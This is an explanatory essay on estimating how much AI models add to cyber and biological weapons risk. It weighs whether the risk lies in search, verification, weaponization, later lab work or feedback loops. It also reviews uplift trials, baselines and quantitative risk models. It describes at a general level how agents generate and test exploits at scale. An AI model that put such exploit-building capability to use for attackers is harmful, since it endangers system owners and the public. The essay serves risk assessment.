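# Search, verification and weaponization in estimates of the risk an AI model adds

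## What marginal uplift, search, verification and weaponization mean

AI developers, governments and outside researchers try to estimate how much a new AI model adds to the risk of serious harm, especially from cyberattacks and from biological or chemical weapons. These estimates guide restrictions on who can get a capability from a model. A developer may block certain requests, vet users, or hold back some of the output. A model can add to the risk by proposing things that might work, by finding out which of them do work, or by turning one that works into a means of harm. What a developer should restrict depends partly on which of these contributions matters most. Most of the public evidence on that question comes from cybersecurity, biology and mathematics.

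For example, a company's programmers give a model the code of a large program, and it returns a hundred suspected vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could let someone do what the software should forbid. Some are real, but others rest on a misreading of the code or describe a flaw that no input can reach. A maintainer has to sort the real flaws from the false reports before repairing anything, and an attacker would have to do the same before using any of them. How much the model helps either of them depends on how hard the flaws were to find without it and how much labour the sorting takes. For the attacker, it also depends on how much work it takes to turn a real flaw into a usable attack.

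The alignment researcher Jan Leike used a similar case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike observed that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a body of code, but can judge a suspected bug much more easily than they could have found it. On that view, producing the list of suspected bugs is most of the work. But if ninety-five of the hundred reports are false and each takes a day to rule out, the maintainer might have done better without the list.

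### Uplift as a difference between two conditions

Marginal uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available. Estimating it requires measuring performance both with the model and with those existing tools. If 10% of a group complete a task with ordinary tools and 30% complete it with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that answers every question in a field correctly gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same answers in an afternoon of searching.

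Nobody can attempt the same task fresh twice, so researchers usually run an uplift trial, which compares a group of people who have the model with a group who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, a good result from people using the model might mean only that they copied what the model would have produced unaided. The paper also expresses uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so 1.0 means no effect. In its survey of public trials, the ratios run from 0.94, in a trial where 15 teams planned biological attacks on paper, to 2.5, in a trial of one of Anthropic's models. Four of the survey's nine entries give no figure for the effect, and four give no sample size.

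The ratio is easy to read, but it can mislead. A model that raises someone's chance of success from 1% to 2% has the same ratio as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, but the second adds far more risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms. It gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

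The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That seems reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but in a small trial everyone can fail even when it is higher. If ten people attempt a task and each has a 26% chance of succeeding, all ten will fail about one time in twenty. Several of the trials in the survey had groups of about this size, and Vaccaro and colleagues want samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

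A trial tends to underestimate uplift when people in the comparison group secretly use an AI model, or when people in the group given the model use it badly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the first problem among the threats to such trials. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without the model and 30% with it, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group will then score 15%, and the trial will show an uplift of 15 percentage points instead of 20. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews in which many practitioners noted that participants use AI less than researchers expect. Some participants do not know, for instance, that a chat tool accepts images. A few interviewees had also seen people rely on the model too much.

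### What the model is compared with

The choice of comparison group can change an uplift estimate more than any of these faults. Suppose a novice completes a task 10% of the time with a search engine, 25% with last year's best model, 30% with a new model, and 60% with a hired specialist's help. The new model's uplift could then correctly be reported as 20 points relative to the search engine, 5 points relative to the older model, or minus 30 points relative to the specialist.

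*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes internet access as the usual baseline, explicit or implied, in studies of weapons and cyber risks. Developers' own policies often use the tools available in a given year instead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it meaningfully helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in general use. For AI research, the baseline year is 2024. These dates may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework.

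Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on whether a model can stand in for scarce human expertise. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work for which they would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic's example of a baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model has to be very good to match such experts. But they are rare and most would refuse to help, so a model that merely equals them could matter a great deal to someone who could never have hired one.

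Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate "pre-AI" baselines, which exclude modern AI, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. A post-AI baseline is useful for deciding on restrictions, because withholding help from one model prevents little if anyone can already get the same help from another, and you can't see that from a figure measured against 2021. But if ten releases each add 5 points to the one before, they add 50 in total, even though each looks like a small step when measured this way.

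Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that a developer can measure a rival's capabilities and safeguards well enough to rely on the comparison. They also point out that the practice would look strange in other industries, since it is hard to picture an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They object to a developer using the post-AI baseline to lower its own safeguards, which does not refute the underlying point about prevention. A pre-AI figure is suited to estimating how far AI as a whole has raised the risk, and a post-AI figure to estimating what restricting one more model would achieve, provided that somebody also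 tracks the total.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose parameters anyone can download, most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. The word "uplift" also has no settled definition, so an uplift figure has no definite meaning without its comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines* records that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the word for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

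### Search, verification and weaponization

A candidate is a proposed answer that nobody yet knows to be right, such as one of the hundred suspected flaws, an untested biological idea or an unchecked proof. Search means producing candidates, including choosing where to look. In a program with thousands of files, picking the twenty that deserve a close reading may take most of the skill.

Verification means finding out whether a candidate is what its source claims. A checker is anything that does this, such as a test program, an expert reader or a laboratory experiment. Weaponization means turning a verified candidate into something a person can use to cause harm.

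Verification and weaponization are different activities, most plainly in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows the rules. When it accepts a proof, the user learns something about the theorem but gains no means of hurting anyone. In software, the two can happen at once. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorized power over a system. If an exploit works against a test copy of the software, the researcher who ran it has confirmed that the flaw is real and also has a working tool.

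Even in software, a flaw can be verified without a full exploit. A proof of concept shows that a vulnerability exists and that an input can reach it, for example by making the program crash, but it need not be usable in an attack. Some defenders ask for a full exploit as proof that a flaw matters, which complicates any restriction on exploits. A working exploit confirms the flaw, but a failed attempt may mean only that the person writing it lacked the skill, so a defender who dismissed every flaw without a working exploit would leave real ones in place.

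Discussions of risk often treat the steps as one. One of OpenAI's two examples of "High" cyber capability in the *Preparedness Framework* is automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the higher "Critical" level, which it described as the ability both to discover unknown flaws and to turn them into exploits, on a wide range of strongly defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. There is a case for this wording, since harm comes at the end of the chain and a model that can do the whole chain is more worrying than one that can do part of it. But the wording gives little guidance about a model that is excellent at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, or the reverse. The Anthropic threshold for novel weapons also covers the whole chain, but it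 names design, verification and the later steps separately, so a reader can at least ask which of them a given model has made easier.

Verification always checks a particular claim, and a person usually has to decide what that claim should be. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the theorem its author had in mind. A test can show that an input crashes a program, but someone must still judge whether the crash would let an outsider do anything forbidden. The blogger Alperen Keles makes this point about ordinary programming, where two people testing the same system would be unlikely to write exactly the same tests.

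### When checking is cheaper than finding

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding the smaller one by trying the primes in order from 2 takes 24 divisions, while confirming the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) explains that with two primes of 1,000 digits each, checking the answer takes a split second and finding it is practically impossible. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difference.

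Sudoku puzzles take many attempts to solve but only moments to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized from such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is because a model improves fastest when something can score its attempts quickly, in large numbers, with little noise and by a standard that everyone accepts. It helps further if the scores show how good an attempt was, not only whether it passed. Wei also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If the law is even roughly right, models should be strongest at search in fields where good checkers already exist.

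Wei acknowledges that some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it improves a population's health would take years. With an answer key or a thorough set of tests, checking takes almost no effort, but someone has to prepare them first. An unsolved problem has no answer key, and a security flaw often lies in behaviour that the program's tests never covered.

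Checking a solution can be harder than finding one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. The intuition that checking is easier owes much to a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, which are, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. Even if they are right, the result applies only to problems that are in the class because their solutions are easy to check.

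A natural reply is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who wants one that stops can refuse any program that does not obviously stop, or can demand a proof along with the program and check that instead. This answers a good deal of the objection, because how hard something is to check depends on what evidence comes with it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but there is no known quick way in general to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the two factors are supplied with the product.

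The reply is weaker where a claim covers every possible case, or where someone has chosen the candidate to deceive the checker. One demonstration can settle the claim "This line of code lets an outsider read the password file", but no single demonstration can establish that "This program has no security flaws", because that claim covers every possible input. An author who wanted to hide a flaw would also put it where the reader was least likely to look. Each of the hundred reports in the opening case is a claim that one demonstration can settle, which favours Leike's view of them. A maintainer who has repaired the real flaws in those reports and wants to know whether the program is now safe has to check a claim about every input, which is much harder.

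### A thousand candidate proofs

Checkers also make mistakes, and when right answers are rare, even a small error rate matters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are right, and a human reader accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The reader accepts 9 right proofs and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Only about 15% of the accepted proofs are right, even though the reader judges about 95% of all the proofs correctly. The check is still useful, because only 1% of the proofs were right before it. An exact checker would accept all 10 right proofs and no wrong ones.

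| Checker | Right proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Share of passed proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Accepts 90% of right, 5% of wrong | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Accepts all right, 5% of wrong | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Accepts 90% of right, 0.5% of wrong | 9 | about 5 | 65% |
| Exact | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from rejecting more of the wrong proofs. A reader who accepted every right proof would raise the share only from 15% to 17%. A second reader with the same error rates would raise it to about 77%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. That is doubtful, because the second reader may well miss the same plausible errors as the first.

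Better search can also raise the share of passed proofs that are right. If 100 of the 1,000 proofs were right, the original reader would pass 90 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 67% of the passed proofs would be right. That is about the same share as the stricter reader's in the table, but with ten times as many correct proofs.

Cybersecurity reports usually use "true positive rate" to mean the share of reviewed findings that prove to be real, which is the 15% in the last column. Statisticians use the same term for the share of correct candidates that a checker accepts, which here is 90%, so a reader who moves between the two fields can easily confuse the two figures.

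An exact checker also makes very poor search tolerable. If a model produced a million proofs and still only 10 were right, a proof checker would return just those 10, though it would need more computing time. The human reader would return 9 of them, mixed in with about 50,000 wrong ones.

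## Four answers to where the risk comes from

Writers give four answers to the question of where a model adds most to the risk. The first is in proposing candidates. An attacker who can test suspected software flaws with little effort lacks only flaws to test, and can tolerate many wrong suggestions, just as a person with an exact proof checker can tolerate a million bad proofs to get ten good ones. The second answer is in checking candidates and turning them into weapons, the third is in the practical work that comes afterwards, and the fourth is in the cycle of proposing, checking and revising. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best evidence for one answer comes from people who lean towards another.

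### Search

Thomas and Erin Ptacek make the fullest case for search in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). They say most flaws are in whatever obscure part of a program handles data from outside, rather than in parts with an obvious security role, such as the code that stores passwords. To find these flaws, a very skilled person had to learn that obscure part in detail. Some exploit developers became experts on how programs draw fonts only because it helped them break into web browsers. They would not take that trouble over a printer or a router. The Ptaceks conclude that "a scarcity of elite attention" protected much of the world's software, and that models are about to end that scarcity.

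The next premise is that attackers can check candidate exploits with little effort. They can run one against a private copy of the software and see whether it works. The Ptaceks call such outcomes "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials".

If so, more candidates mean more successes. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of becoming a working attack, a hundred candidates give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. An agent, a model that works through a task with tools and little human direction, is not limited by human patience, so the number of candidates depends mainly on the budget. The Ptaceks expect attackers to stop choosing their targets carefully and "just aim at everything".

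The arithmetic doesn't hold if the candidates all fail for the same reason. One experienced researcher the Ptaceks consulted expected layered defences to have roughly this effect, keeping exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find. The Ptaceks reply that each further layer gives an agent another version of the same problem. A second researcher agreed that agents would produce working attacks on almost everything, but thought these would be variations on documented methods, and that many techniques have never been written down. The Ptaceks accept that this leaves room for the very best human researchers. They add that in fifteen years of full-time work, the findings with the most impact tended to be boring.

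The Ptaceks also expect agents to write complete exploits, so their essay covers more than search. Their main example combines search with verification. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a model write vulnerability reports across a whole program and then check each report in a separate run. The Ptaceks report a success rate of almost 100% for the search and the check together.

The argument that the risk comes from search would be hard to defend if real flaws became far more plentiful but successful attacks did not. This could happen if attackers already know of more usable flaws than they have time to use. The argument is also much weaker in biology, where testing even one candidate takes laboratory work.

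### Verification and weaponization

On this second view, the scarcer skill is working out which suspected flaws are real and building something that uses them. A list of a hundred suspected flaws can't hurt anyone until somebody does that work.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) came close to this position in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, when they explained why Anthropic had limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. They wrote that the model could find complex vulnerabilities, but that "what concerned us most in our internal testing" was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and join those blocks into complete attacks. They also expect exploit development to need much less specialist expertise once models this strong are widely available. If so, the uplift goes to people who could not have hired or become such specialists.

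The case for verification comes from people who have had more candidate flaws than they could check. In early 2026 Anthropic used an earlier model to look for flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Three researchers confirmed the first flaw by hand, and by the time they had submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, which moved much of the checking to Mozilla's staff.

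*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) puts the same idea in general economic terms. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which is fixed. Verification therefore becomes the limit on how much of the output anyone can safely use.

Their argument is about the whole economy, and an attacker's position is different. A company that sells unchecked work may be held responsible for it, but an attacker can try a doubtful exploit on a test copy of the software and discard it if it fails. Human time also matters much less where a program can do the checking. Their argument therefore applies better to a biologist with a hundred untested ideas than to an attacker with a hundred suspected software flaws.

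An unconfirmed candidate harms nobody, but that alone doesn't show that confirmation is where the risk comes from, since an attack nobody has thought of is also harmless. Every step in the chain is necessary, and marginal uplift depends on which steps were difficult without the model. One way to find out would be to give unskilled people a list of verified flaws in a test system, with no help in using them. If they did nearly as well as people who had both the list and a model's help with exploits, that would show that getting the list was the difficult part.

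### Later practical steps

Others think most of the difficulty lies in the work that remains after a model has written down all it can. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues this in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that a biological agent, "whether designed by humans or by AI, is not a weapon", because people still have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it. Each stage needs different skills, and contamination or poor handling at any stage can ruin the whole effort.

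Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main historical example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a facility in Kazakhstan had to produce. The facility received detailed protocols and samples but still took five years. Its staff filled the gaps only when a team from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments. Some of the missing knowledge belonged to individuals, but some existed only in teams that had worked together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice can't tell whether a model's instructions are right, and that an expert would still have to validate them in a laboratory.

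Even modest help with laboratory work could matter as much as excellent help with planning. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the plan is sound and is carried out correctly, and an untrained person has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and, given a sound plan, a 1% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is then 0.2%. A model that only raised the chance of a sound plan to 90% would raise the overall chance to 0.9%, while one that instead raised the chance of carrying it out to 5% would raise the overall chance to 1%.

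Ho and Berg (2025) set out the sceptical view, which they don't fully share, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and found that these didn't fully address two major objections. The first is that weapons work needs hands-on skill, which people learn by doing and which a written test can't measure. The second is that it needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice.

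Ho and Berg think people may overstate two obstacles, tacit knowledge and access to facilities. Expert virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and written tests can partly capture some tacit knowledge. Many people already have access to suitable facilities, and an attacker may not need them. Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out.

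Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This shows that a determined person can do difficult practical work outside an institution. It is weaker evidence about biology, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that biological agents are sensitive to handling. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that standard kits and cheaper materials have already lowered some of the physical barriers. It also mentions a pilot with eight participants in which even those without a model did surprisingly well, though the laboratory tasks were basic.

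An attack also requires intent, which has to come from the attacker. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on conversations with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience, and attributes the rarity of biological attacks to limiting factors such as skill and access to facilities. However, rarity is hard to interpret. Making attacks easier could change a great deal if they are rare because the people who want to carry one out can't, but it changes little if they are rare because almost nobody wants to.

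An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and would have to do all the work themselves. If those with AI mentors succeeded far more often, sceptics would find it hard to maintain that the need for hands-on skill keeps amateurs out.

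The essay also notes that a model's failure on an ordinary test of dangerous capability is reassuring, but passing doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Laboratory trials may share this limitation. Ho and Berg warn that a trial can overestimate uplift if it supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and can underestimate it if participants have less time or motivation than a real attacker.

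This third answer is much stronger in biology than in software. SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, says in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that a model can find a flaw, write the exploit and operate directly within a digital system, while biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and work with them. SecureBio therefore does not expect a single clear line at which a model becomes biologically dangerous.

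### Novices and experts

The trial that Planned Obsolescence proposed would recruit non-experts, as published laboratory studies have often done. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, tested people with no laboratory experience, reasoning that the gap between describing a threat and carrying it out is especially large for them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had earlier distinguished language models, which could give many more people access to existing capabilities, from specialised biological design tools, which could raise the limit of what anyone can do. If language models mainly widen access, that is another reason to study people who lack it.

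Some critics reply that studies should focus on experts rather than novices, because experts benefit first. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may already have the practical skill and the laboratory. A model that supplies one missing piece helps someone who has all the others far more than someone who has none. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, people with partial training may have had dangerous help for years, so a safety threshold based on novices would be crossed too late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 letter attacks in the United States.

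Some of the evidence supports this. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, it found that the model made optimistic plans, guessed at some figures and misjudged quantities by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward. As with the thousand proofs, the expert is better at checking the candidates and so gets more out of the same set. Anthropic had already judged in June that the preceding model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

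The people who gain most may be trained biologists working outside their specialty. In a defensive planning exercise in the Mythos 5.1 tests, PhD-level biologists worked with skilled users of language models to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it for comparison, and nobody tried the plans out.

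The main argument for continuing to study novices is that there are so many of them. As an invented example, suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass attack if able. A country of 100 million people then has about 100 such people, while its 50,000 trained biologists would include 0.05 on average. A model that raised each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would add as many expected successful attacks as one that raised each expert's chance by 20 percentage points. This example leaves out the possibility that an expert's attack would do more damage, but it shows that experts can gain first without accounting for most of the added risk.

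*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups and levels of expertise, which seems right. It predicts that state programmes will gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest improvement could matter more when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment. Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. A trial can partly address this by having each expert do one task with the model and a matched task without it. If experts gained little in such trials on tasks where novices improved a lot, the claim that experts gain first would be wrong for those tasks.

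### The loop

The fourth answer is that the danger lies in a model that proposes something, checks it, learns from the result and tries again. The arguments so far treat the model's help as separate parts, but on this view it is a mistake to ask whether proposing or checking matters more.

A lock with eight dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 100 million combinations. Someone who can test only whole combinations may need to try them all. Someone who hears a click whenever a dial is in the right position needs at most 80 attempts. Opening the lock that quickly requires both turning the dials and listening for clicks, and there is no sensible way to say what share of the result is due to each.

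Anthropic observed in March 2026 that Claude did best when it had a separate tool for testing its output, because the tool's feedback let it keep revising until it succeeded. Anthropic was describing how to find and repair flaws, and did not claim that this feedback loop is where the risk lies, but an attacker's agent could benefit from feedback in the same way. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity work done with and without such feedback. In 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report any bugs, and software projects received a flood of worthless reports, whereas agents that use feedback can improve an exploit step by step.

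In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan gives the most precise account of when the loop of search and verification becomes dangerous. He calls a task "industrialised" when an organisation's ability to do it is limited only by how many tokens it can spend, tokens being the units of text that models process and customers pay for. This requires an agent that can search for solutions without human help and a way to verify them that is accurate, fast and automatic. Exploit development meets both conditions. In Heelan's experiments, agents built more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw, and as the challenges got harder, more spending kept producing solutions until the budget ran out. The target was much smaller and simpler than the comparable part of a major browser, so the experiments don't establish how far this extends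 to larger, more complex targets.

Heelan also identifies where the loop may break down. An agent can develop an exploit offline and fail a thousand times without consequences, but once inside someone else's network, it has to search where one wrong action can get it detected and thrown out. Heelan suggests watching for companies that successfully sell agents to run live computer systems without human staff, because those agents also can't retry after a mistake such as deleting a customer's main database. If general-purpose models can do that job, they can probably do more of an intruder's job too.

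In biology, each pass through the loop usually takes physical work, so a model can't repeat it thousands of times in a night. Automated laboratories could change this, and one of the capabilities SecureBio tracks is writing code to operate laboratory machines.

The case for the loop would weaken if feedback mattered little. To test this, a researcher could give two copies of a model the same budget, let one check and revise as it goes, and have the other write all its candidates before anyone checks them. If the second copy did about as well, its success would come from search followed by ordinary checking, and those two contributions would be easier to separate.

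### Where the four answers disagree

People who attribute most of the risk to search, or to verification, assume that uplift can be divided between steps. Testing this would require measuring the gain from a model's search alone and from its verification alone, then comparing their sum with the gain from both together. In the lock example, the sum differs greatly from the combined gain.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model that can find flaws can also exploit them. In March 2026, Anthropic judged that its best public model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last very long. By May, Cheng and colleagues were explaining why Mythos Preview's exploits had worried them most. If the two skills always develop close together, a developer will rarely have a model that is strong in only one, and it matters somewhat less in practice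 whether the risk comes from search or weaponization.

The share of reported flaws that turn out to be real also matters. An attacker who knows that 95 of every 100 reports are real hardly needs to check them, so the value lies in the reports themselves. If only 5 are real, the attacker still has most of the work to do, unless they can test all 100 automatically.

In biology, the main factual dispute is whether skill on written tasks carries over to the laboratory. If it does, models' rapid improvement on written tests is direct evidence of rising risk. Otherwise, a model could answer every question correctly and an untrained person using it might still be unable to do the laboratory work.

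Finally, the four answers differ on whether a developer can restrict one step alone. Restricting a step works only if users can't do it themselves. Anyone can run a suspected exploit against their own copy of a program, so an attacker loses little if a model refuses to confirm that the exploit works. Someone with an untested biological idea and no laboratory can't test it themselves, but without a laboratory they may not get far even with a model's help.

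## Whether uplift can be divided between steps

The simplest published risk models treat harm as the end of a chain of steps that must all succeed. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the chance that someone completes the chain. An AI model raises some of these probabilities and may leave others unchanged. The uplift is the difference between the product with the AI model and the product without it.

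That difference cannot be divided between the steps, even when there are only two. Suppose a team of mathematicians wants to settle a conjecture. They have a 0.1 chance of finding a correct proof and, once they have it, a 0.2 chance of managing to check it, so their chance of success is 0.02. A model could help with either step or both.

| Help from the model | Finding | Checking | Success | Gain |
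|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | – |
| Finding only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Checking only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The two separate gains sum to 0.14, but the joint gain is 0.38. The other 0.24 can't be assigned to either step, because it appears only when the team has both kinds of help. A team gains little from extra proofs if it can't check them, or from better checking if it has no proofs to check.

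When the two kinds of help are added one at a time, each one's share of the gain depends on the order. If help with finding comes first, it adds 0.08, and help with checking then adds 0.30. If help with checking comes first, it adds 0.06, and help with finding then adds 0.32. Finding therefore accounts for 21% of the total gain of 0.38 in the first order and 84% in the second.

A developer doesn't need these shares to decide what to restrict. A team with both kinds of help has a 0.40 chance of success. Losing the help with finding lowers that to 0.08, and losing the help with checking instead lowers it to 0.10. Restricting either kind of help therefore removes most of the gain, if the team can't get the same help elsewhere.

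### Independence is an assumption

If a team has a 0.1 chance of finding a correct proof, multiplying by 0.2 gives the exact chance that they both find and check one, provided that 0.2 is their chance of being able to check a correct proof they have found. Often nobody knows that second number, so the analyst uses a general figure for checking instead, which assumes that the two steps are independent.

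Suppose half of all teams are strong and half are weak. Strong teams find a proof with probability 0.18 and check it with probability 0.36, while for weak teams the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.04. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.2, but the average chance of success is about 0.033, over 60% higher than the product of the averages, 0.02, because the teams that find proofs are mostly the strong ones, which are also better at checking them.

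Help with one step can also change the chance of succeeding at the other. Suppose a model raises the team's chance of finding a proof to 0.5, but the proofs it finds are so long and strange that the team's chance of checking one falls to 0.05. The chance of both finding and checking a proof is then only 0.025, hardly better than with no help.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reported that most current risk models assume independence. They consider this "rarely justified", since an AI model good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. But replacing the assumption takes a lot of work, because someone has to estimate each correlation. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has forty-five. The estimates may also be so uncertain that including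 them doesn't improve the result.

### How researchers estimate the steps

Two December 2025 papers from SaferAI are the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on such a chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

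The researchers begin with scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, far too many to study, so the researchers kept those that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to show some effect of AI. For each scenario, they calculate the expected damage in a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Experts estimate the chance for each step assuming the previous step succeeded, which partly addresses the independence problem.

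The researchers then estimate a baseline, the level of risk when attackers get no real benefit from AI. They base it on past incidents, industry statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews every figure. To test whether this review catches errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

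There is almost no direct data on how AI changes the factors, so the researchers use benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts what value a factor would have if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably do. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, which some scenarios require, so for those steps the experts have to extrapolate from quite different skills.

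Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and estimate again. One scenario took 50 such estimates from each expert. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which produces a spread of possible totals.

### Human and simulated experts

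The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked through only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five kinds of security professional. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

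On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. When Murray and colleagues combined the factors, the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times that calculated from the simulated ones.

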